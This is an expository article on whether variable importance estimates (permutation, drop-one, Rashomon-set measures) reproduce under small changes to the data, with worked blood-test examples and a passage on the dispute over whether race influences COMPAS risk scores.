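# Reproducibility of variable importance estimates under small changes to the data, in science and criminal justice

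## What variable importance measures, and what it means for it to reproduce

Variable importance is a number that measures how much a model, or a prediction task, depends on one input variable. Researchers use it to ask, for example, whether race matters to a risk score or a gene matters to a disease. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses it to estimate how much COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending, relies on race and sex. Geneticists use it to pick out a few genes from several thousand.

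Standard measures of variable importance can disagree about the same variable in the same data, and any of them can shift when a few records change. So a claim like "the importance of race reproduces" can be checked only once someone specifies the measure, the model or models, and the change to the data.

### Three measures

The oldest measure is the regression coefficient. A linear regression predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs,

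$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p ,$$

with the weights that make the squared error smallest. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in the prediction when $x_j$ goes up by one unit and the other inputs stay where they are. It depends on the unit (income in dollars gets a coefficient a thousand times smaller than income in thousands), so analysts usually rescale the variables before they compare coefficients.

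Many models have no coefficients. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, has none, and for it Leo Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), proposed what is now called permutation importance. The analyst takes the fitted model, shuffles one variable's values among the records so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

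$$\text{Perm}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big] .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is the error on one record, $\tilde{X}_j$ is the shuffled variable and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other variables. Fisher and colleagues use the ratio of the two errors instead of their difference, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means the error doubles.

Drop-one-variable importance, which most of the literature calls LOCO (leave one covariate out), requires a second model. The analyst removes the variable, trains again by the same procedure to get $f_{-j}$, and compares the errors:

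$$\text{Drop}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big] .$$

Since two models enter the formula, Fisher and colleagues point out that it does not measure how much either of them relies on the variable. They treat it as a property of the fitting algorithm. (There are other measures, among them the impurity importance that random forest software reports by default, but these three are enough to show the difficulty.)

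### Why two correlated variables can look both useless and useful

Suppose an outcome $Y$ equals a defendant's prior arrests plus prior convictions plus random noise, each with variance 1. The analyst has enough records for a linear regression to recover the true coefficients, both 1. The model's mean squared error is then 1, the variance of the noise. How that error changes depends on how strongly arrests and convictions are correlated.

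| Correlation of arrests and convictions | Coefficient of each | Rise in error, one shuffled | Rise in error, one dropped | Rise in error, both dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

In the bottom row, dropping either arrests or convictions barely increases the error, but dropping both makes it about five times as large. When arrests are dropped, refitting the regression raises the coefficient on convictions from 1 to 1.99, so convictions account for the contribution of both. When arrests are shuffled instead, the model isn't refitted, so it still puts a weight of 1 on a column that now holds other people's arrests. It loses what arrests contributed and adds noise of the same size, which is why the shuffling figure is 2 in every row.

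Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derived how both measures behave in linear regression. Shuffling $x_j$ raises the squared error by $2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$ regardless of the other variables, while drop-one importance shrinks towards zero as $x_j$ becomes more correlated with them. They also showed that permutation importance follows the regression coefficient, while drop-one importance follows the t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. A variable with a large coefficient but a small t-statistic can therefore rank high on permutation importance and low on drop-one importance.

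Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Shuffling shows whether a score already in use depends on a variable, while dropping the variable shows whether the score could predict as well without it. Confusing the two is dangerous when the variable is race, because its drop-one importance would be near zero if the remaining variables were good proxies for it.

When variables are correlated, shuffling one of them can produce records that could not exist, such as a person with ten convictions and no arrests. The model's error on such records may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou describe this problem in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). One remedy is to draw replacements only from values that are plausible given the person's other variables. In their simulations, this conditional shuffling and the measures that refit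 the model ranked the variables in the same order, and all of them gave two correlated variables less importance as the correlation rose.

The disagreement is easy to find in real data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals. The model explained 90 percent of the variance on test data. Permutation and drop-one importance both placed temperature, season, humidity and the time since the start of the records among the top six variables, but in different orders. A good fit therefore does not show that the measures will agree. The clinical guide *Developing clinical prediction models* notes that correlation among the inputs harms interpretation but not predictive performance.

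### One model, all good models, and the process behind the data

Each of these numbers can also describe different things. Importance to one fitted model is the easiest to compute and to overinterpret. Ewald and colleagues give an example where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, neither is related to $Y$, and the model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. The model always predicts zero, but shuffling $x_1$ raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so an irrelevant variable gets a large importance. This can happen by accident. In their simulation, a regression trained on 7,000 records picked up the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two nearly identical variables, and permutation importance flagged both because the model used them, even though neither was related to the outcome.

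A variable's importance can differ greatly between models that predict almost equally well. In the arrests example with correlation 0.99, a model that ignores convictions and gives arrests a coefficient of 1.99 has an error of 1.02, compared with 1 for the best model. Its permutation importance is zero for convictions and nearly 8 for arrests. A model that instead ignores arrests and gives convictions a coefficient of 1.99 is just as accurate as the first, but the two importance values are swapped.

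In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show the same thing in loan data from the credit scoring company FICO. Scrambling the variable for the share of revolving credit in use raised the error of a logistic regression by 23 percent. It did not change the error of a two-layer additive model, though the two models had similar test accuracies of 73.1 and 73.8 percent.

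The name for such a collection of models is the Rashomon set: all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one's. In symbols,

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon \} ,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the type of model (all linear regressions, say, or all small decision trees), $L(f)$ is now the model's average error, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the benchmark and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, take the best model on the data at hand as the benchmark. Fisher and colleagues prefer one fixed in advance, which makes the theory simpler, and they call the lowest and highest importance of a variable within the set its model class reliance.

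The data don't determine $\varepsilon$, and the choice matters. In the arrests example, the set includes a model that ignores convictions only once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.0199, which is exactly the drop-one importance of convictions before rounding. The two values match because drop-one importance is the accuracy lost by ignoring a variable, provided the class includes models without that variable and the refit finds the best of them.

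The name "Rashomon" goes back to Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four people describe the same violent incident differently. Breiman used "Rashomon Effect" to mean that many different equations have about the same error. His simplest example was a regression that can use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them come within 1 percent of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations, one using variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27 and another using 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22. He asked which was better, given that each "tells a different story about which variables are important".

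Scientists usually want to know how important a variable is to the process that produced the data, but they never observe that process. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many models fit equally well, an analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data. Some results partly connect a variable's importance in a model to its role in the process. Ewald and colleagues prove that if both the full model and the model refitted without the variable are the best possible, a non-zero drop-one importance means that the variable carries information about the outcome that the other variables lack. The corresponding result for permutation importance needs assumptions about how the inputs depend on one another. But they concede that constructing a best possible model with certainty is virtually impossible in practice.

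### None of these is a causal effect

Even perfect knowledge of the associations would not be enough to predict what happens when somebody intervenes. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose model predicts a disease from its symptoms. The symptoms may be very important to the prediction, but treating them does not affect the disease.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, classify the possible meanings of "matters" by what it would take for a variable not to matter. For race and a risk score, they find several answers already in use as fairness criteria, and a score can meet one criterion but fail another. Demographic parity requires the scores to be statistically independent of race, while equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same actual outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires that an intervention on race would leave the scores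 unchanged.

They also prove that when an experimenter assigns a variable at random, it has no association with the outcome if and only if it has no causal effect on it. Experiments that switch off single genes come close to random assignment. Even in these experiments, switching off one gene may alter another only through a chain of intermediates, which makes the first gene a poor drug target if the aim is to act on the second directly. An experimenter cannot assign race to a defendant, and variable importances computed from court records cannot substitute for random assignment.

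### Ways of changing the data

A perturbation is a small change to the dataset. The mildest kind replaces one record, such as a defendant or a patient, with another that could just as well have been in the dataset. Deleting a record is a similar change. Analysts who delete each record in turn, a procedure called the jackknife, are often looking for influential observations, which are records whose removal changes an estimate much more than removing a typical record would.

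Larger perturbations change many records at once. Subsampling repeats the analysis on random subsets, such as half of the records, drawn without replacement. The bootstrap draws a new dataset of the same size from the original records with replacement, so some records appear two or three times and, in a large dataset, about 37 percent do not appear. A fresh sample consists entirely of new records.

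These tests differ greatly in severity. For a simple average over 1,000 records, replacing one typical record moves the result by roughly 0.1 percent of the spread in the data, while drawing a fresh sample of 1,000 moves it by about 3 percent. Stability after replacing one record is therefore weak evidence that a result will reproduce. If the result does change, it is fragile, either because it depends on an influential observation or because two variables were nearly tied. Stability under the bootstrap is better evidence, but every bootstrap sample reuses the same records. If one hospital's laboratory mislabelled its samples, those errors carry over into the bootstrap samples, and only new data can reveal them.

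The variation in importance estimates also depends on what the analyst recomputes. Resampling the test records while keeping one trained model shows how precisely we know a variable's importance to that model. Retraining on each resample adds the variation that comes from the training data, which is usually what a reader wants to know about. Shuffling also adds some noise, since two random shuffles give slightly different answers. Fisher and colleagues remove this noise by averaging over all possible pairs of records.

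### Score, rank and conclusion

Stability is the degree to which a result stays the same under a specified change, where "result" can mean the score, the rank or the conclusion drawn from them. Suppose gene A scores 0.31 and gene B scores 0.30, and replacing one patient changes the scores to 0.30 and 0.31. The ranks have swapped even though the scores have hardly changed. The conclusion that gene A is the most important no longer holds, but the conclusion that both genes matter still does. Scores can also change while ranks stay the same, as when every score halves in a new sample but the order is intact.

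Breiman's paper reanalyzes data on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each. In an earlier analysis, variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 had been selected as the important ones for survival. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples, found that none of the four was selected in more than 60 percent of them, and wrote that the original choice "cannot be taken too seriously". Breiman then ran a random forest, and variables 12 and 17 stood out on permutation importance. A forest using either variable alone had an error rate of 14.3 percent, and using both did no better. The two variables carried much the same information about survival, so a selection procedure that had picked one would gain little by adding the other. Diaconis and Efron had printed the variables chosen in ten of their samples, and seven of the ten included 12 or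 17. The claim that survival depends on something both variables measure is therefore more stable than the claim that variable 12 matters, although seven samples out of ten is thin support.

When an importance finding fails to reproduce, the cause may be that there are too few records to estimate importance precisely, or that good models disagree. Breiman saw that these two causes are easily mixed, because when many models have close to the lowest error, a slight change in the data makes the fitting procedure switch from one to another. He reported that removing a random 2–3 percent of the records could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. The causes are still separate, because more data fixes only the first. The arrests example assumed unlimited records, and the model that ignores convictions was still only 2 percent worse. In small samples, the set of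 good models, called the Rashomon set, also varies. Donnelly and colleagues took 500 bootstrap samples of a dataset with 124 records and found that the size of this set ranged from ten models to more than ten thousand.

Stability checks are poor at catching errors in the analysis. Ewald and colleagues cite a demonstration that variables made of random noise can appear important when the analyst computes importance on the same records that trained the model. Using held-out records remedies this. An analyst who skips that step can rerun the whole procedure on a hundred bootstrap samples and consistently find that the noise variables appear important.

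## How one changed record can reverse a ranking: a worked example

Rudin and colleagues warn that an importance estimate can change when an analyst swaps a single observation. A made-up dataset of 100 patients, small enough to check by hand, shows how this happens. Half the patients have a disease (outcome 1), and each has taken two yes/no blood tests, A and B. Test A is wrong for 20 patients and test B for 21.

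| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 69 | 11 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

The analyst fits a decision tree with a single split, which uses one test and predicts disease when that test is positive. The fitting procedure tries both tests and keeps the one with fewer errors, so it picks A. (Most tree software compares a measure of impurity instead of counting errors, but near-equal variables cause the same trouble there.)

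Shuffling A's results among the patients makes them useless for predicting the disease. Since half the patients are ill, the tree is then wrong half the time on average, and A's permutation importance is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Shuffling B changes nothing because the tree doesn't use B, so B's importance is 0.

Now suppose one patient is replaced by another, and both have the disease. A was right about the first patient and B was wrong, but the reverse is true for the second. A now makes 21 errors and B makes 20, so the procedure picks B, and B's importance is 0.30 while A's is 0. Each test's accuracy has changed by one percentage point.

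The drop-one-variable measure from the previous section works better. If the analyst removes A from the original data, the refitted tree uses B instead and the error rises from 0.20 to 0.21, so A's drop-one importance is 0.01, while B's is 0. Changing the one record reverses this order too, but the small values show how little the choice between A and B affects the error.

### Averaging over bootstrap samples

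An obvious remedy is to stop relying on one tree. Suppose the analyst draws many bootstrap samples of 100 patients and fits a tree to each. What decides each contest is the number of patients for whom only B is wrong minus the number for whom only A is wrong. In the original data this lead is 1. Across bootstrap samples it averages 1, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100\,(0.10 + 0.11 - 0.01^2)} \approx 4.6 .$$

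A lead of 1 is small compared with a spread of 4.6. Ties occur in about one sample in twelve. If a coin toss settles them, the procedure picks A in about 59 percent of samples before the replacement and about 41 percent after it. The last row below gives the average permutation importances across all these trees, with each tree scored on all 100 patients.

| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
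|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the test alone | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance, one tree | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Drop-one-variable importance | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Share of bootstrap samples won | 59% | 41% | 41% | 59% |
| Permutation importance, averaged | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Averaging cuts the shift in A's importance from 0.30 to about 0.06. The order still reverses, as it does in every row of the table, because the data contain almost no information about which test is better. The tests differ in correctness for only 21 patients, who split 11 to 10. The right result to report is a tie, because a tree needs one of these tests but the data don't show which.

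Deleting each patient in turn changes the data less than the bootstrap does, and it makes the ranking look more stable than it is. A wins outright in 89 of the 100 runs and ties in the other 11. The bootstrap's 59 percent is much closer to how often A would win in new groups of 100 patients.

### Near-ties

Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, separate two steps that the example combines, computing a score for each item and then sorting the scores. The first step is often stable. When the scores are shares of a vote among $n$ people, for instance, deleting one voter moves the whole set of scores by a distance of at most $\sqrt{2}/n$. Sorting is discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change in two nearly equal scores can swap their ranks. Much of the theory on recovering a true ranking assumes a minimum distance between the scores, but Liang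 and colleagues point out that real data often violate this assumption. In the Netflix ratings, many of the top films have almost identical averages.

How large does the gap have to be? *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) gives a simple bound. For two independent importance scores with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a gap of $\Delta$ between their means, the chance that they come out in the wrong order is at most

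$$\frac{v_1 + v_2}{\Delta^2} .$$

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is cautious because it holds for any distribution. For 95 percent confidence it requires a gap of about 4.5 standard deviations, whereas bell-shaped scores would need about 1.6. The gap between the blood tests' error rates is far smaller than either, at about 0.2 standard deviations. This comes from comparing the squared gap, 0.0001, with the variance of the difference between the error rates, about 0.0021, which is the right variance to use because the tests' errors overlap.

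A stable selection gets harder as the list of variables grows. For the top 10 out of 1,000 variables to be the same every time, each of the 10 has to rank above each of the other 990, which makes 9,900 comparisons. Most of the margins are large, but those between variables near tenth place are usually small.

A selection procedure can report near-ties. In *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024) fit a model to many resamples, record the share of resamples each candidate wins, and return every candidate that a slight change in those shares could put clearly in front. The selection rule comes from *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024), where it returns several labels for an ambiguous case. Liang and colleagues extend it to lists, so that a top ten keeps the first nine items and adds every close contender for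 tenth place.

With two candidates, the rule returns both whenever their shares differ by less than $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$. The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of records and on how often the user will tolerate contradictory answers when one record is deleted. For 100 patients, a tolerance of 5 percent and a very large number of bootstrap samples, the formula in Adrian and colleagues gives a threshold of about 0.30. The shares of A and B differ by 0.17, so the rule returns both tests before and after the replacement.

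The rule protects against contradictions after deleting one record, but it does not guarantee that the test it names is the better one. If B alone had been wrong for 12 patients instead of 11, A would have won about 66 percent of the bootstrap samples. The difference would have been 0.33, and the rule would have named A alone, although 12 against 10 is hardly better evidence than 11 against 10.

### Substitutes and forced choices

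A one-point difference in accuracy became a 0.30 difference in importance because the tree could use only one test. A regression that uses both tests changes less. With each test and the outcome coded as +1 or −1, least squares without an intercept gives coefficients of 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B. Replacing the record swaps these values, so each coefficient changes by 0.05. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, brings the two closer together. With a penalty weight equal to the number of records, they are 0.24 and 0.22, and each changes by about 0.01.

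The Lasso penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients instead, which sets some of them to exactly zero. With a strong enough penalty, it keeps A with a coefficient of 0.04 and drops B. After the replacement, it keeps B and drops A. The coefficients change little, but a paper that lists "the selected variables" would list a different one. Many analysts then refit without the penalty on the selected variable alone, which would give a coefficient of about 0.6 to test A before the replacement and to test B after it.

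Such contests are common when variables are correlated. A and B agree on 79 of the 100 patients, so adding one to a model that already contains the other improves it little, and a procedure designed to select few variables will drop one of them. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) describes a case with two real signals, each of which has a close substitute. A high stability score may be appropriate for all four variables, but a model containing all four would be redundant. The paper suggests reporting several models, each with one variable from each pair.

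Counting how often each variable is chosen can mislead. Ten interchangeable variables would each be chosen in about a tenth of the bootstrap samples, and a weaker variable without substitutes could outrank all of them. Setting a cut-off on the count doesn't help much either. If an analyst reports only the variables chosen in at least 60 percent of the samples, neither blood test qualifies, though every tree uses one of them. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the analyst reports A before the record is replaced and B afterward.

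Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in the models it produces. His main example was subset selection, which looks for the best regression with a fixed number of variables, because "changing just one data case" can greatly alter the result. He also listed decision trees and neural networks as unstable, and ridge regression and nearest-neighbour prediction as stable.

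One of his simulations had 60 cases and 30 variables. He left out each case in turn and used a stepwise procedure to choose six variables, which gave 60 models. The models fitted the data about equally well, but their errors against the true relationship varied about ten times as much as their fit did. When he repeated this with the garotte, a method that shrinks coefficients gradually instead of deleting variables, error and fit varied by about the same amount. The data were the same, so the extra variation in error came from the all-or-nothing choice of variables.

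Breiman was mainly concerned with prediction, which instability also made worse. He measured how much accuracy an analyst loses by estimating which model in a sequence is best instead of knowing it. With cross-validation, the average loss was 10.5 for subset selection, 3.6 for ridge and 3.1 for the garotte. He reduced the loss for subset selection to 4.9 by adding random noise to the outcomes, reselecting the variables 50 times and averaging the resulting models. But an average of six-variable models generally uses many more than six variables, so the analyst loses the short list that made subset selection attractive. Stability also didn't guarantee accuracy. When a few variables had large effects and the rest had none, even the best ridge model predicted worse than the best models from the other methods.

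A decision tree chooses its first split, divides the records into groups, and then chooses the next splits separately within each group. If two variables nearly tie for the first split, one changed record can change the groups used for every later split, and so change which variables appear far down the tree. Neural networks can give different answers even when the data stay the same. Breiman trained a small one 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions, which had about equal test error but each gave a different picture of the data.

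### Why a sparse method cannot be uniformly stable

A method is sparse if it gives many variables a weight of exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that this property conflicts with a strict form of stability. Write $f_S$ for the model trained on dataset $S$, $f_{S \setminus i}$ for the model trained without record $i$, and $\ell(f, z)$ for the error of model $f$ on a record $z$. An algorithm is uniformly stable with bound $\beta_n$ if

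$$\big|\,\ell(f_S, z) - \ell(f_{S \setminus i}, z)\,\big| \le \beta_n$$

for every dataset $S$ of $n$ records, every deleted record $i$ and every test record $z$. For ridge regression $\beta_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For the Lasso it doesn't shrink at all, however much data the analyst collects.

The proof uses duplicated variables, as in this simple example. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical in a million records and both equal the outcome. One more record has $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and outcome 0. With that record in the data, the best sparse model puts all its weight on $x_1$ and predicts the record correctly. Without it, the two variables are identical, so a model that puts all its weight on $x_2$ is just as good. Removing one record can therefore shift all the importance from $x_1$ to $x_2$. The model that uses $x_2$ predicts roughly 1 for the removed record, an error of nearly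 the full range of the outcome.

Ridge regression avoids this because it penalizes squared weights, so splitting a weight between two identical variables incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. Without the extra record, it gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal weights. Adding the record shifts the split slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the dataset grows, provided the penalty grows in proportion to the number of records. However, ridge regression keeps both variables, and would keep all of them if there were fifty copies. Xu and colleagues conclude that the designer of an algorithm has to trade stability against the ability to drop redundant variables.

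Some Lasso results can be stable despite the theorem. "Uniform" means the bound has to hold for even the worst possible dataset, and the proof constructs one with exact duplicates. If the selected variables have no close substitutes and the gaps are wide, a sparse method can return the same list every time. The theorem rules out guaranteeing stability before seeing the data. Still, highly correlated variables are common enough that the problem arises in ordinary work. *ControlBurn* (2021), which presents a method for choosing a small set of variables for a tree ensemble, notes that an arbitrarily small change to the data can alter the chosen set when variables are highly correlated. It adds that getting both sparsity and stability may require a very large dataset.

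### When one record does not matter

In the blood test example, replacing one patient can add one error to A's count and remove one from B's, so it changes the gap between their error rates by at most $2/n$. With 100 patients, that is 0.02, which is enough to reverse the ranking because the gap was 0.01. If the tests had made 20 and 30 errors instead, reversing the order would take at least six replacements.

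A larger sample has the same effect. In the next table, as in the example, only A is wrong for 10 percent of patients and only B is wrong for 11 percent. The last column is calculated as if these proportions also held in the population.

| Patients | A's lead in errors | Replacements needed to reverse the order | Chance that a fresh sample favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 75% |
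| 10,000 | 100 | 51 | 99% |

With 1,000 patients, replacing any single record cannot reverse the ranking, but one in four fresh samples of the same size would. The effect of one record shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while sampling noise shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Over a wide range of sample sizes, a ranking that no single replacement can reverse may therefore still fail to reproduce in a fresh sample.

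As in the arrests example, good models still differ on a variable's importance even with more data. At 10,000 patients, the tree that uses B gives A no importance and is still only one percentage point worse than the tree that uses A.

Another way to limit the damage is to use smooth estimators, which keep the scores from jumping. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, name penalties such as ridge's and averaging over resamples as the two standard ways to make predictions less sensitive to one record, and statisticians have proved that such averaging works. But stable predictions don't imply stable importances. If A and B were exact copies, a model that switched from A to B would make the same prediction for every patient, yet the permutation importance would move entirely from A to B.

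The limit of $2/n$ depends on measuring error by counting mistakes, because each patient can contribute at most one. A regression that minimizes squared error has no such limit. A record with an extreme value can pull a coefficient much further than a typical record does, as happened in research on executions and homicide. Even a large sample does not prevent this if a few records largely determine the coefficient.

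## The dispute over whether race influences COMPAS risk scores

In May 2016 the American news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *Machine Bias* reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. It also reported that criminal history could not explain the disparity, because a statistical test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later offending, age and sex. The second claim is about variable importance, and researchers have argued about it since, mostly using the same records.

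Northpointe, which sells COMPAS and now trades as equivant, keeps the formula secret and publishes only a description of it, so nobody outside the company and its customers can check the formula to see whether race influences the scores. The score combines a defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and several subscales that summarize criminal records and questionnaire answers. Race is not a listed input, so it could affect scores only through inputs that differ between racial groups. The dispute is over how much of a difference between groups remains after adjusting for age and criminal history.

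### ProPublica's regression

Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describe the test. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. Each COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10 and carries a label of low, medium or high risk. For 6,172 of these defendants they fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a medium or high label:

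$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,\text{Black} + 1.308\,\text{under 25} - 1.356\,\text{over 45} + 0.269\,\text{priors} + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a medium or high label. The remaining terms cover other racial groups, sex, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether police arrested the person again within two years. The model includes age only as three bins: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

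The coefficient of 0.477 means that a Black defendant's odds of a medium or high label were 61 percent higher than those of a white defendant with the same values on the other inputs. The well-known 45 percent figure instead compares probabilities, for a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later arrest. His chance of a medium or high label is 17.9 percent if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black, a ratio of 1.45. For an otherwise identical man under 25, the chances are 45 and 56 percent, and the ratio is 1.27.

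A similar regression for the violent score, with 4,020 defendants, gave a race coefficient of 0.659. ProPublica's other figure, that Black defendants were 77 percent more likely to get a higher violent score, comes from this regression.

The race coefficient is almost seven times its standard error in the general recidivism model and about six times in the violent recidivism model, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for either result. If the finding is wrong, the cause is in the model or the data.

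### The first replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, and ProPublica published a point-by-point response. Northpointe objected, among other things, that the regression runs backwards because it predicts a score from a later arrest. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made the same objection and suggested that ProPublica had mixed up its independent and dependent variables. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether Black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants, not trying to predict who would reoffend. It said it had included later arrests in case a real difference in risk explained the gap.

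Including later arrests in a regression doesn't fully adjust for risk, because an arrest is a noisy sign of it. Suppose half of group X has a 60 percent risk of arrest and the other half 20 percent, while everyone in group Y has a 20 percent risk. A perfect score labels the 60 percent people high and everyone else low. Among the people who are never arrested, a third of group X has a high label, and nobody in group Y does. A regression that adjusts for arrests would show a gap between the groups even though the score is right about every person's risk. So the race coefficient could be positive because of differences in risk that age, priors and one yes/no outcome don't capture.

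Flores and colleagues also argued that Northpointe had built these scales for people on probation or parole, whereas ProPublica had tested them on people awaiting trial. ProPublica's defence was that Broward County mainly used the scores before trial. Flores and colleagues objected to merging the medium and high labels, and to treating a difference in average scores as bias in itself.

Their own test reversed the regression, predicting rearrest from age, sex, race and the COMPAS score for 5,278 Black and white defendants. Being Black multiplied the odds of rearrest by 1.45 in the model without the score, but adding the score reduced this figure to 1.09, which they could not distinguish from 1. Rearrest rates at a given score were also roughly the same in both groups. Among defendants labeled high risk, 73 percent of white defendants and 75 percent of Black defendants were arrested again.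 They concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias.

Flores and colleagues tested whether people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in both groups, while ProPublica tested whether similar people get similar scores. A score that used race as a direct input, weighted to match rearrest rates, would easily pass the first test and fail the second. The Flores result is therefore good evidence about predictive bias, but it gives little evidence of how much the score depends on race.

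### Reading the age effect off the lowest scores

Four years later, the dispute turned to the role of age. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from ProPublica's data and the company's guide for practitioners. They worked with the raw score, a continuous number that the company converts to the 1–10 scale.

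The guide gives the violent score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest have negative weights. The other inputs, such as past violence, can only raise the score. The lowest possible score at a given age is therefore that of someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has zero on every subscale. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the contribution of age alone. Under the guide's formula, that edge should be a straight line.

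It turned out to be a curve. For the general score, Rudin and colleagues approximated it with three line segments, where $a$ is age in years:

$$f_{\text{age}}(a) = \begin{cases} -0.056a - 0.181 & a \le 33.27 \\ -0.033a - 0.961 & 33.27 < a < 49.82 \\ -0.021a - 1.534 & a \ge 49.82 \end{cases}$$

The violent score falls much faster at the youngest ages, by 0.205 points a year until almost 22. On that curve, an 18-year-old starts 0.92 points above a 24-year-old. The difference between a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old is only slightly larger, at 1.09 points. ProPublica's regression puts 18- and 24-year-olds in the same age bin.

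This matters for race because Black defendants in Broward County were younger when scored, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in ProPublica's middle bin, so the regression does not adjust for the difference, although the general curve drops by 0.34 points between them. Any age effect the bins miss can show up in the race coefficient. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also noticed that ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the date of scoring, so someone scored at 23 could land in the middle bin.

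Keeping or removing a few records could move the curve much more than it could move an average over thousands of people, because the lower edge of the scores depends entirely on extreme records. If one 45-year-old is recorded as 25, that person's score sits far below everyone else's at 25 and becomes the edge there. Rudin and colleagues fitted the curve for the general score to 100 people and the one for the violence score to 92, about two for each year of age. Before that, they fitted a polynomial to the lowest scores and removed everyone more than 0.05 points below it, on the grounds that these people's ages were probably wrong. This removed fewer than ten people for each score.

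There are still reasons to trust the curve's general shape. A computer program calculates the score, so people with identical inputs should get identical scores, and at many ages several people on the edge did have exactly the same raw score. Rudin and colleagues also worried that the curve might come from having more young defendants, since larger groups contain more extreme values. They drew at most 150 people from each age and refitted the polynomials, which hardly changed. That check addresses the larger number of young defendants, but it doesn't test how much the curve depends on the few people they removed or on the assumption that people at the edge have zeros on the unobserved subscales.

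### Whether race helps predict the rest of the score

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the curve from each defendant's score and tried to predict the remainder. They used age, age at first arrest and criminal history, with and without race, in four kinds of model. The errors below are root mean squared errors for the general score, in raw-score points. The last column is calculated from them.

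| Model of the remainder | Error without race | Error with race | Rise in squared error when race is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.573 | 0.562 | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 3% |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 6% |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 4% |

Rudin, Wang and Coker judged the models' errors with and without race to be nearly the same, and concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race beyond age and criminal history. Their 2018 preprint gives different errors from the published version for the linear and boosted models without race (0.572 and 0.520), but this does not affect the argument.

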